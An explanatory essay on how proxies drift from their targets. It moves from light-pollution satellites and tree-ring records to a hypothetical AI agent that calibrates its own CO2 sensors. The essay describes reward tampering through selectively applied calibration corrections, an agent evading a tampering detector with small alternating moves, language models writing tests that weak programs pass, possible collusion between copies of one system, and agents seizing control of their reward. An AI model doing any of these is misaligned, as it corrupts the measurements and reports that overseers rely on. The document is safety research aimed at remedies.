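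| Lamp | Satellite signal | Sky glow for fully dark-adapted eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3000 K LED | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 4000 K LED | 0.62 | 2.7 |

In the simple model, the switch to 4000 K lamps multiplies the slope between satellite signal and sky glow by about 4.4.

Suppose a government wants its citizens to see the stars again and rewards an agent for darker satellite images. The table ranks the lamps in opposite orders for the satellite and for stargazers, so the agent would install the 4000 K lamps, which are the worst for seeing stars. It could do this without tampering with the sensor, which would still be working perfectly. It could even make the new lamps 60% brighter than the old sodium lamps without raising the satellite signal.

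The agent could also exploit the time of the satellite's pass by leaving every billboard on until 1 a.m. Mediafax's *Lumea devine tot mai luminoasă noaptea* reports that the images in a newer satellite study were taken after midnight, usually between 1 and 4 a.m. France's light emissions fell by 33% from 2014 to 2022, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2026), and Mediafax links the fall to towns that switch off their street lamps after midnight. Switching them off saves energy and gives wildlife some darkness, but it does little for someone looking for stars at 10 p.m.

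Evening lighting may already explain part of the discrepancy. Bará and Castro-Torres found that the change of colour could explain the whole gap only in some circumstances, such as when the volunteers' eyes had fully adapted to the dark. If the changeover takes 20 years, correcting for colour raises the satellite's figure from 2.2% to about 4 or 5% a year, still well short of 9.6%. They suspect that shop lights, advertising and other sources near the volunteers have grown quickly, and that many of these are switched off before the satellite passes.

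Chelan County in Washington State unintentionally made the agent's choice when it replaced 3,693 sodium lamps with LEDs, mainly to save energy but also in the hope of a darker sky (Hung, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *Changes in night sky brightness after a countywide LED retrofit*). The new lamps were fully shielded, gave about half as much light as the old ones, and were mostly the warmer 3000 K type. All five of the county's cities became darker in satellite images. In Cashmere, where the county replaced 82% of the street lamps, the satellite signal fell by 20%. But a calibrated camera on a nearby mountain showed that the sky overhead had become 60% brighter. The exact figure is uncertain because it compares only one night before the change with one night after, though the weather was similar. The camera's filter also blocks the LEDs' blue peak, which suggests that the true increase was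 larger.

### Tree rings

Trees near the cold limit of their range grow more in warm summers. Scientists compare the width of their rings, or the density of the wood, with thermometer records from the past century or so, then use older rings to estimate temperatures before those records began. *On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests* (D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues, 2007) reviews what happened when the relationship between tree growth and temperature weakened.

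Gordon Jacoby and Rosanne D'Arrigo first reported the problem in 1995, after comparing spruce trees in Alaska with temperature records. The records showed strong recent warming, but the trees' growth had not increased to match. In a later analysis covering all of Alaska, the correlation between year-to-year changes in ring width and in summer temperature fell from 0.62 in 1910–1969 to 0.31 in 1970–2002. Other researchers found similar changes in Canada, Siberia, the Alps and Japan, though many sites showed none.

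D'Arrigo and colleagues discuss many possible causes:

- Warmer summers dried the soil, so water began to limit growth instead of warmth.
- Temperatures passed the level at which the trees grow best.
- Heavier winter snow melted later and delayed the growing season.
- Air pollution harmed the trees or dimmed the sunlight reaching them.
- Thinning of the ozone layer let through more ultraviolet light.
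- Trees respond mainly to daytime temperatures, which rose less than the daily averages that scientists were using.
- Statistical methods for removing the effect of a tree's age distorted the most recent decades.

Many of these factors changed over the same decades, so researchers can't separate their effects using the tree-ring record alone. D'Arrigo and colleagues think the causes probably vary with place and species.

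At a site in Canada's Yukon, tree growth rose with July temperature up to about 12.4 °C and fell above it. Summers since the 1960s have consistently been warmer than that, so the relationship between ring width and temperature has reversed, though a different correction of the local thermometer record makes the effect weaker. This is an extremal failure that occurred without anyone optimizing for wide or narrow rings. If designers had rewarded an agent for cooling the region, using narrow rings as the sign of a cool summer, the agent would have increased its reward above 12.4 °C by warming the region.

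A proxy can fail even after a long record of agreement with its target. Researchers compared eight northern tree-ring sites with six further south. The two sets tracked each other fairly well from medieval times, where the data are thin, until about 1950, and then diverged. Fourteen sites is a small sample, but if the result holds, a proxy that had worked for centuries failed within a few decades because conditions changed. If an agent were changing the conditions on purpose, fifty years of agreement would be weak evidence that a proxy would keep working for the next ten.

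### A second kind of measurement

In both cases, people found the decay by comparing the proxy with a different kind of measurement, using volunteers' star counts to check the satellites and meteorologists' thermometer readings to check the trees. More satellites of the same design would also have missed the blue light. Sampling more trees might have raised suspicion, since trees at a single site sometimes responded to warming in opposite ways, but only the thermometers could show which group was still following temperature.

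Knowing how an instrument works can give earlier warning. *Monitoring transition* (2019) calculated that the switch to LEDs could lower the satellite signal while the sky became visibly brighter, four years before Kyba and colleagues published the star counts. Hung and colleagues also expected the satellite to miss some of the new light in Chelan County. Nobody seems to have predicted the tree-ring problem this way. Many of the records weakened around 1970, and the first report came about 25 years later. An agent could make similar predictions about its own proxies. But if its reward depends on the satellite images, the only way it gains from knowing that they miss blue light is by exploiting that flaw.

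### Combining unlike proxies

Rewarding the agent on several proxies that fail for different reasons may help, and tree rings give this idea some support. In Alaska's Wrangell Mountains, ring width stopped following temperature after about 1970, but wood density at the same sites kept following it, and researchers could still use density to estimate past summer temperatures.

How the designers combine the proxies makes a difference. Suppose they add a ground-based meter that responds to colour as human eyes do in daylight. Bará and Castro-Torres's figures give the following results for an agent that replaces sodium lamps with 4000 K LEDs:

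| Change | Satellite signal | Ground meter | Sky glow for fully dark-adapted eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of light | −38% | +4% | +173% |
| 10% less light | −44% | −6% | +145% |

If the reward is the average of the two instruments, the agent gains from the first option. If the reward follows whichever instrument shows the worse result, the agent loses slightly from the first option but gains from the second. The second option improves both readings, yet it makes the sky more than twice as bright to fully dark-adapted eyes. Few people in a lit city have such eyes, but even to partly adapted ones the sky is about 27% brighter. The combination fails because neither instrument weights blue light as human eyes do at night. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several metrics leads to much the same dynamics as using one. An additional proxy removes some of the agent's easy options,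 and the agent then searches among the rest.

Proxies can also fail together without an agent causing it. On Alaska's Seward Peninsula, tree-ring width and wood density both stopped tracking temperature. Both are measured in the same trees, so a drought or a loss of sunlight can affect them at once.

When different kinds of proxies disagree, someone has to decide which to trust. In Chelan County, the camera and a hand-held light meter both showed a brighter sky, while the satellite and the two researchers' eyes indicated a darker one. Hung and colleagues trusted the camera because they had calibrated it against stars of known brightness, knew that the satellite did not detect blue light, and considered the change too small for anyone to judge reliably by eye.

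An agent also needs a trusted measurement of its target to tell which proxies to drop. Wilson and other researchers built a temperature record from 15 tree-ring series that still agreed with local thermometers. It showed the Northern Hemisphere warming by 0.18 °C per decade from 1970 to 2000, compared with 0.32 °C in the thermometer record. The gap disappeared when they compared the tree rings with summer daytime temperatures instead of annual averages, so the rings may have been tracking a slightly different target. The researchers could choose the 15 series only because they had thermometer readings to check them against.

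Designers can also keep one measurement out of the reward, so that the agent gains nothing by influencing it. No city earned money for better star counts, which probably helped keep the counts a fair check on the satellites. For the CO2 agent, air samples from high-flying aircraft could be such a check, because capture plants beside the surface stations would hardly affect them. But someone other than the agent would have to compare the samples with the station readings and have the authority to change the reward.

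## How self-calibration can become reward tampering

An agent that works alone for decades has to correct its own sensors. If its reward depends on the same sensors, each correction also changes its reward. The CO2 agent's reward is minus the average of its detectors' corrected readings, where

corrected reading = raw reading + correction

If a detector has drifted up by 2 ppm, the agent should set the correction to −2 ppm, but the same correction is tampering if the detector hasn't drifted. In both cases the agent changes one number in one program, and its reward goes up. The agent often can't tell from its data whether the detector really drifted.

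Real evidence can also support several corrections at once. Suppose two groups of 200 detectors used to agree, and group A now reads 1 ppm higher than group B:

| Explanation | Correction | Change in the network's average |
|---|---|---|
| Group A drifted up | Lower A by 1 ppm | −0.5 ppm |
| Both groups drifted equally, in opposite directions | Lower A and raise B by 0.5 ppm each | 0 |
| Group B drifted down | Raise B by 1 ppm | +0.5 ppm |

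An engineer could defend any of these. The agent's reward is highest if it blames group A. If an inspector later asks why it lowered those readings, it can produce records of a real disagreement.

### Tampering, selection and habit

In open tampering, the agent applies a correction with no evidence behind it, such as an offset of minus 50 ppm. An inspector can see that the correction is false by comparing it with the calibration records.

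Motivated selection is harder to catch. The agent takes real measurements and calculates the corrections properly, but applies only the corrections that raise its reward. Each one it applies would pass inspection, because the fault is in leaving out the others.

Calibration can also become biased without the agent intending it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before high reward. Suppose the agent calibrates sometimes in the morning and sometimes in the afternoon, and the afternoon heat makes the corrected readings slightly low, which earns slightly more reward. Afternoon calibration then becomes more common, even if the agent doesn't know why.

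*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows a related effect in a toy model. The reward depended only on each action's hidden quality, but actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality and had no effect on reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action displayed the trait, training couldn't change how common it was. Similarly, learning can bias the CO2 agent's calibration only if the agent doesn't always calibrate the same way.

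An agent that selects on purpose and one that selects out of habit can leave identical records. They probably call for different responses, because the first may look for a way around a new rule, while the second's habit gives it no reason to.

### Thirty years of favourable corrections

Small choices can add up to a large error. Suppose the detectors don't drift, but the agent can't be sure of this, so once a year it estimates how far the whole network drifted over the past twelve months. Each estimate is off by a random amount, typically 0.1 ppm, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. Because each estimate covers only the past year, later corrections don't undo earlier errors.

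An agent that applies every correction accumulates thirty independent errors in thirty years. The expected sum of these errors is zero, but the actual sum typically has a size of 0.1 × √30, or about 0.55 ppm.

Now suppose the agent applies a correction only if it lowers the readings, which happens in about half of the years. If the errors follow a bell curve, their average size is 0.1 × √(2/π), or 0.08 ppm. The agent's expected gain is therefore

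½ × 0.08 = 0.04 ppm a year

or 1.2 ppm after thirty years. An agent with more choice can gain more. If it calibrates five times each year, with independent errors, and keeps the result that gives the lowest readings, its expected gain is about 0.12 ppm a year:

| Policy | Expected error after thirty years | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| Apply every correction | 0 | 0.55 ppm |
| Apply only corrections that lower the readings | −1.2 ppm | 0.32 ppm |
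| Calibrate five times a year and keep the lowest result | −3.5 ppm | 0.37 ppm |

An error of 1.2 ppm hides less than six months of CO2 rise at the recent rate, so this is much less harmful than letting the detectors drift by half a ppm a year. It is also hard to prove, because an agent that applied every correction would still end up at least 1.2 ppm too low about once in 70 cases by chance.

Adding detectors makes the difference clearer. If the agent calibrates 400 detectors separately and applies every correction, the random errors mostly cancel, and the network's average is typically off by less than 0.03 ppm after thirty years. If it chooses which corrections to apply to each detector, the average is still 1.2 ppm too low, because selection biases the errors in the same direction.

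The agent can make the same gain when the detectors do drift. Suppose their readings fall by 0.5 ppm a year, as the manufacturer's tables correctly predict, and the agent also measures the fall with a typical error of 0.1 ppm. Each year it corrects the readings by the smaller of the two figures. It again gains 0.04 ppm a year on average, although nearly every correction raises the readings and so appears to go against its interest.

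A reliable reference standard would limit this error. If the agent compares the detectors with a gas cylinder of known concentration every year, each comparison measures their total error, not just the past year's drift. An agent that accepts only favourable results then keeps the lowest one so far. After thirty years, the expected underestimate is about 0.2 ppm, instead of 1.2 ppm.

### Where calibration fits in the theory of tampering

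In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out what an agent could gain by interfering with its reward. These diagrams show the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to change something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

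For the CO2 agent, three paths matter:

- **Intended work:** action → atmosphere → readings → reward
- **Input tampering:** action → how the detectors respond to the air → readings → reward
- **Reward function tampering:** action → program that computes the reward → reward

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering in a small grid world where the agent is supposed to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. A user corrects the program if the agent walks past them, but the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. A standard agent gets the most reward by making the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collecting both. In another version, the program is correct but depends on what the agent's camera sees. The agent can add fake diamonds to the camera's picture, and it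 gets the most reward by filling its view with them.

A false calibration correction can be either input tampering or reward function tampering, depending on where the designers store the correction. Suppose the correction subtracts 2 ppm from the reading. If the detector's own software does the subtraction, a false correction is input tampering, because it changes how the detector responds to the air. It is reward function tampering if the reward program does the subtraction.

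A similar question came up in the comments on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner. An AI system told to make a function run faster had overwritten the timer to return zero. One commenter saw this as hacking the measure itself. Another counted the timer as an input, like a camera, but agreed that borderline cases probably exist.

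The classification matters because one of the main remedies works only for the reward function. A standard agent evaluates a plan by the rewards it expects to receive, including any that come from a reward function it has changed in the meantime. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the agent evaluates all future states with the reward function it has now:

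standard planning: Σ R(future state, *future* reward function)
current-function planning: Σ R(future state, *present* reward function)

Suppose the detectors' raw readings average 390 ppm and the reward program adds 10, then takes the negative of the result, so the daily reward is −400. The agent evaluates a plan to change the +10 to −40. A standard planner calculates a reward of −350 under the plan, which favors making the change. A current-function planner still adds 10 when it evaluates the plan, so it calculates −400, the same reward as without the change.

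### What current-function planning leaves open

The agent still has a reason to protect its present reward function if it foresees that a new one would lead it to act differently later. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe another version that plans as if its present function will guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the squares, and it collects diamonds as intended.

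A correction that shifts all readings equally wouldn't usually change the CO2 agent's plans, so even the protective version would have little reason to resist it. But if the reward included a bonus for readings below 400 ppm, a correction of +5 would make the bonus harder to reach, and the protective agent might try to keep the old correction. For their results, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption would fail if, for example, a power company set its prices by the agent's corrected readings.

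Current-function planning also doesn't protect the inputs. The agent could still gain by blowing clean air into a detector's tube, or by changing a correction in the detector's software. The guarantee covers only planning, so if the agent also learns from the rewards it receives, a correction that lowers the readings will still strengthen whatever habits came before it.

Everitt and colleagues suggest protecting the inputs by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. The correction then becomes part of the predictive model that turns readings into beliefs about CO2. If the agent evaluates plans with its present model, it gains nothing from planning to adopt one that would make its results look better. But an agent that foresees how a new model would change its behaviour may protect the old one, including its outdated calibration. Designers could reduce this problem by treating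 each detector's bias as an unknown quantity within the model, so that new evidence changes the agent's estimate of the bias without replacing the model. The estimate would still depend on the model's assumptions about how detectors age.

Input tampering was defined as changing the relation between the world and the reading beyond its intended range, but motivated selection can stay within that range. Suppose the designers allow corrections of up to 0.3 ppm a year. An offset of minus 50 ppm is clearly outside this range, but an agent that selects corrections of typically 0.1 ppm will stay inside it nearly every year. The designers would have to specify how the agent chooses its corrections, as well as how large they can be. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) notes that tampering can be "tricky to define precisely", even when people's intuitions about particular cases are clear.

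### A fixed rule and a permanent record

The governments could write a calibration procedure before they leave. It would specify when to measure, how to average the results and how to calculate the correction. The agent would have to apply every correction, whether it raised or lowered the readings. In the thirty-year example, this reduces the expected gain to zero, leaving only the random error of about 0.55 ppm.

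Everitt and colleagues point out that designers could in theory prevent input tampering by giving reward only while the agent follows one exact policy, but that programming that policy directly would usually be easier. Neither approach is realistic for the CO2 agent's whole job. Calibration is a much smaller task, and programming it directly seems practical.

The main weakness of a fixed rule is that its designers can't anticipate everything. Suppose the rule adds 0.5 ppm a year to make up for fading lamps, and in year twenty the agent installs detectors whose lamps don't fade. Ten years later the corrected readings are 5 ppm too high. Someone has to change the rule, and if the agent does it, the agent regains the freedom the rule was supposed to remove. The agent may also influence the measurements that go into the rule, for example by choosing which cylinder to use.

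Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that uses the reward function it *would* have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Under a similar, more flexible rule, the CO2 agent could use the corrections it predicts it would have obtained by servicing every detector on a standard schedule. It would then gain nothing by skewing the actual calibrations. But it would have to predict how the detectors would have aged under that schedule, and after twenty years without an outside standard those predictions may be poor.

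If the agent also keeps its raw readings separate from the corrections, as Argo does, people can undo a bad correction in year fifty. But this can't reverse what the agent has already done in response to the wrong rewards, and it doesn't help if the agent has warmed a detector or filtered its air, because then the raw readings themselves are wrong.

The record has to include the corrections the agent rejected in order to expose motivated selection. In the thirty-year example, an inspector with a full record would see that the agent applied every downward correction and rejected every upward one. Even the applied corrections alone would look suspicious, because if upward and downward corrections were equally likely, the chance of fifteen downward corrections in a row would be about 1 in 33,000. An agent that chose between its own measurements and the manufacturer's tables would be harder to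 catch, because all its corrections would go in the expected direction.

### A separate calibrator

The governments could instead assign calibration to a second program whose reward doesn't depend on the CO2 level, so it would gain nothing by lowering the readings. They could train it by secretly adding artificial drift to some detectors' readings and rewarding it for finding the right corrections.

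This would deal with motivated selection and with habits that lower the readings, as long as the two programs stay independent, which may be hard to ensure for fifty years. The CO2 agent would control the calibrator's electricity and spare parts, and could decide which of its measurements to supply. If both programs were copies of one AI system, they might also cooperate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that copies of the same highly capable system may naturally collude because they share goals.

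An independent calibrator also lacks an outside standard, so it would still miss any drift that all the detectors share. The agent's errors would no longer come from tampering, but they could still be large.

### Decoupled approval

In the remedies so far, the agent still learns from feedback on the actions it takes, and those actions can change the feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) breaks this connection. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to evaluate the other, and learns only from that evaluation.

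Suppose the CO2 agent is equally likely to choose an honest calibration, which the supervisor rates 1, or a false offset, which the supervisor rates 0. Once the false offset is in place, it adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. The average ratings that the agent sees are then:

| Method | Honest calibration | False offset |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the action taken | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Decoupled approval | ½ × 1 + ½ × 11 = 6 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |

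With ordinary feedback, the false offset looks far better. With decoupled approval, half of all questions arrive while the offset is in place, whichever action they are about. Both ratings therefore rise by 5 on average, and honest calibration keeps its lead of 1. In general,

average rating seen for an action = true approval + average distortion

and the average distortion is the same for every action. Uesato and colleagues prove that learning therefore moves in the right direction on average, provided that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action the agent might ask about.

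The method was tested in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent collects apples and its latest rating is represented by the distance between two blocks that it can push, a base block and an offset block. Each new rating moves the offset block to a distance measured from the base block's original position. The next rating therefore corrects any push to the offset block, but pushing the base block makes every later rating wrong, much as a false calibration constant affects all later readings.

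Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learner with secure, correct rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

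The learner with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate roughly shows how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval matched that rate. Much of the improvement over the standard learner came from using approval at all. These agents consider only the approval of their next action, so they have no reason to seek future opportunities to tamper. The figures are averages of only two training runs.

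The tampering detector was a neural network that ended the episode when it detected tampering. It worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The CO2 agent could similarly get around limits on the size of each correction by making many small ones.

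Decoupled approval is well suited to handling a false offset in the CO2 detectors, because an offset shifts every reading equally. But the method needs a supervisor who can judge the long-term effects of each action, and the CO2 agent has no supervisor for fifty years. The governments could leave an approval program in place, but it would have to evaluate calibrations using the agent's own records.

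Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the rating only when the agent asks about that same action. Faking evidence of drift could be such an action. If the agent warms a group of detectors until they read 1 ppm too high, an approval program will rate "lower this group by 1 ppm" more highly than before, but its rating of "build another capture plant" won't rise. The extra approval goes to the false correction instead of spreading evenly over everything the agent might ask about. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough, but they leave this question for later research.

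### Do agents seek reward?

These remedies matter most if capable agents will want to tamper, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that they may. Their idealized agent has to learn its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent can't tell whether its goal is that state of the world or the sending of the reward. No observation can rule out the second possibility, which gives the agent a reason to take control of the reward. For the CO2 agent, "keep the concentration low" and "keep the number in the reward program low" fit the past equally well as long as the number has matched the concentration.

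Bengio and colleagues compare such an agent to a grizzly cub that does tricks for fish but can simply take the fish once it is fully grown. Similarly, an AI system that understands computers may work out that all its past rewards came from high values in one memory location. Writing to that location would be the best way to get reward. A cautious agent would wait to do this until people couldn't stop it, but the CO2 agent would have little reason to wait because nobody is watching it.

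In 2022 Turner disputed the assumption that training produces an agent that wants reward, arguing that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and behaviours led to it, and that these need not be about reward. If an agent earns reward while working out how to capture CO2, it may come to care about capturing CO2. It would then have a reason *not* to tamper, because the false rewards would train it to care about something else. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't guarantee that they want it either. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main goal.

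The disagreement is therefore mostly about what training produces. Bengio and colleagues describe tampering as the rational choice for an agent intent on maximizing reward, and assume that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize its expected reward. Turner's essay denies that reinforcement learning produces such agents by definition. It argues that current language models mostly find unintended ways to appear to complete a task, and that this differs from wanting a high reward signal for its own sake.

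Turner's claim is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly after each reward. His argument applies less clearly to the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton propose, which has a world model that predicts its reward and could use those predictions to compare plans. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on an online forum, notes that the writer Gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

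Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. Recent evidence points the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, later versions of the model sided more often with what they believed their grader rewarded. The paper counts a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader to serve some other goal, so the result doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake.

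This dispute matters less for self-calibration than it might seem, because an agent can bias its calibration without caring about reward. If low readings and clean air always went together in training, the agent might have learned to value the low readings. It would then prefer corrections that lower them, even if it didn't care about the number in its reward program. An agent that valued clean air would want accurate detectors, because bad ones would mislead its plans. But if it kept learning from its rewards, it could still develop the habit of calibrating in the afternoon.

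## What AI agents do when they maintain their own tests

Nobody has left an AI agent to calibrate its own sensors for decades. In the closest experiments, agents write software and maintain its tests over hours or days. A test resembles a calibration because the agent relies on it to judge its own work and can also change it. But tests don't wear out, and researchers can rerun an old program exactly as it was, while they can't return a detector's ageing lamp to its earlier state.

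### Ten rounds of Breakout

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, gave seven language models a weak program for playing an Atari game and a set of tests for it. In each of ten rounds, a model read the code and the test results, then rewrote both the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers also scored each final program on 30 games the model never saw, under changed conditions such as controls that sometimes repeated the previous move. They call the difference between the two scores the verifier-deployment gap.

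In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score of 1.00, but its programs averaged 7.4 points in the hidden games, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. Across five games, all 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the programs did worse than random play.

Some models never found a good program but wrote tests that a bad one could pass. Others found a good program and then lost it. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 on Breakout, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-score stayed near 1.00. A model can give a bad program a high self-score without cheating. If it misunderstands how the ball moves, it can build the same mistake into the program and the test. Part of the gap between the self-score and the Breakout score may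 also come from the changed conditions, which the models could not observe.

Stricter rules for the models' own tests helped little. One rule allowed only changes that made the tests harder, and another required each new program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of the six models in this comparison averaged lower real scores than with no rule.

### An audit the agent cannot see

Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit. After each round, their software plays the current program and the proposed one on a separate set of secret games. It accepts the new program if

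new score ≥ old score − a small allowance

and otherwise restores both the old program and the old tests. The model learns only whether the software accepted its change. The table shows average Breakout scores over three runs, and the ± figure is half the distance between the best and worst run:

| Model | Self-score without audit | Real score without audit | Real score with hidden audit | Real score if the model sees audit scores |
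|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.94 | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.91 | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.99 | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.00 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.77 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |

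The audit doubled GPT-5.5's average, though only to half the human score. Runs varied so much that GPT-5.5's best run without the audit scored at least about as high as its worst run with it. Gemini is the only model whose figures show that every audited run beat every unaudited one. Hiding the audit's scores seems to matter for some models. When GPT-5.5 could see them after a rejection, most of its gain disappeared.

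Much of the benefit may come from keeping old versions rather than from outside evidence. In a smaller comparison, Guo and colleagues gave four models the same number of attempts under each condition. The programs averaged 7.7 points without protection, 13.9 with a gate that kept the old version when the new one failed the models' own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. The models' own tests were therefore good enough to prevent most of the losses. In the main experiment, however, GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 with the same kind of gate.

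An audit also can't produce a good program if the model hasn't found one. On three other games, auditing raised the real score in nine of twelve cases, but two models stayed at −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score.

### When good and bad changes look alike

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see:

chance of rejecting a good change + chance of accepting a bad one ≥ 1 − TV

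Here a bad change is one that makes the program worse. The total variation distance, TV, measures how different good and bad changes look to the agent. It is the largest gap between the probabilities of any observable event after a good change and after a bad one. Suppose TV is 0.1 and a gate accepts 90% of good changes. Acceptance depends only on what the agent observes, so the acceptance rates for good and bad changes can differ by at most 10 percentage points, and the gate must accept at least 80% of bad changes. Its error rates, 10% on good changes and at least 80% on bad ones, therefore add up to at least 0.9, which is the lower limit of 1 − TV.

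If all the CO2 agent's detectors drift together, and the data look the same as they would if the air had changed, TV is zero and any rule the agent uses to decide whether to recalibrate does no better than a coin toss. An agent's own evidence can still be useful in other cases, as the smaller Breakout comparison shows. An outside audit also helps only if it can distinguish good changes from bad ones.

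### A judge that always gave the same score

An automated check can stop working without producing an error. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) examines a company's platform that improves its own AI agents. Before the platform trained a model on new data, a language model judged how varied the data were. It was supposed to give a lower score if examples from one task dominated.

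In the setting the company used, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied 33% of the examples or 83%. Wang and Qi call this silent gate collapse. They found it in 9 of 37 configurations, all with the smallest of three judge models. That model was used in 33 of the 37, so the count alone is weak evidence that the problem is specific to it, but both larger models responded to the imbalance when given identical data.

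A tester can expose the fault by deleting all information about the property the judge is supposed to measure and checking whether the scores change. In this case they stayed at 0.250. The same judge worked when the data came from six tasks instead of three, and its score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as one task came to dominate. Engineers therefore have to repeat the test whenever the setup changes. A precise instruction also helped. When told to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half the examples, the judge did so in all 30 matched runs, compared with none under the original wording.

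An engineer could test a CO2 detector in the same way by feeding it air with no CO2. A stuck detector would still give its usual reading. Lu (2026) points out in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that repeated agreement is not enough to justify trusting a learned judge, even though forty identical scores may look like reliability.

### Undoing a bad change

Wang and Qi also tested whether a platform can undo a change to an agent's instructions. Agents vary from run to run, so even an unchanged agent got the same result twice on 95% of the test tasks. After the researchers restored a stored copy of the old instructions, the agent matched its earlier results on 95% of tasks. They then hid the old instructions and had an AI system write a replacement. This test used a different set of tasks, on which the unchanged agent repeated its results 98% of the time. With the AI system's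 three attempts at a replacement, the agent matched 75%, 83% and 90% of its earlier results.

Restoring a stored copy doesn't undo what happened while the change was in use. Three platform-approved changes altered the results of 17% of tasks, beyond normal variation. The average score barely moved because improvements and new failures almost cancelled out.

Saved versions of a system can also show whether a test has changed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "evaluator drift" for changes in how a test scores the same system. The paper recommends scoring saved versions with both the old and the new test under the same conditions, so that any difference in scores must come from the test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes adding a protected reference to check which of the two tests is right.

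With such precautions, changing the tests can be useful. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes an agent whose checking program improves along with it. A new checker replaces the old one only if it meets set criteria on the same comparisons. The method improved results on nine benchmarks, partly because of the changes to the checker. According to *VeriEvolve* (2026), other recent systems that revise their own evaluators still validate them against something external, such as a benchmark, a proof checker or human judgment.

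### Changes that turn out worse in use

Even a fixed outside test can approve a harmful change, because using the new program may alter the world around it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, use the term improvement fidelity for how well an improvement on a test predicts an improvement in actual use:

test improvement = new test score − old test score
real improvement = new program's value in the world it creates − old program's value in the world it creates

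A test can be accurate overall and still have poor improvement fidelity. Suppose 100 programs have true values spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and a test scores them all correctly except for two neighbours, whose scores it swaps. Its average error is only 0.0002. But if the agent's only proposal is to replace the better neighbour with the worse one, this bad change passes the test every time.

One study compared test results with real improvements in 90 simulated cases from two poker games and a multi-agent game. In 51 of them, none of the updates that scored highest on the test was truly among the best. In a separate poker experiment, the share of apparent improvements that were actually harmful rose from 2.5% when the other players adapted for one step to 51.7% when they adapted for eight.

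Wang and colleagues suggest using expensive, realistic trials only when the result could change which update is chosen. In a driving simulation, the updates chosen this way fell short of the best available one by an average of 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when the trials were picked at random. In one of the poker games tested, the method made almost no difference.

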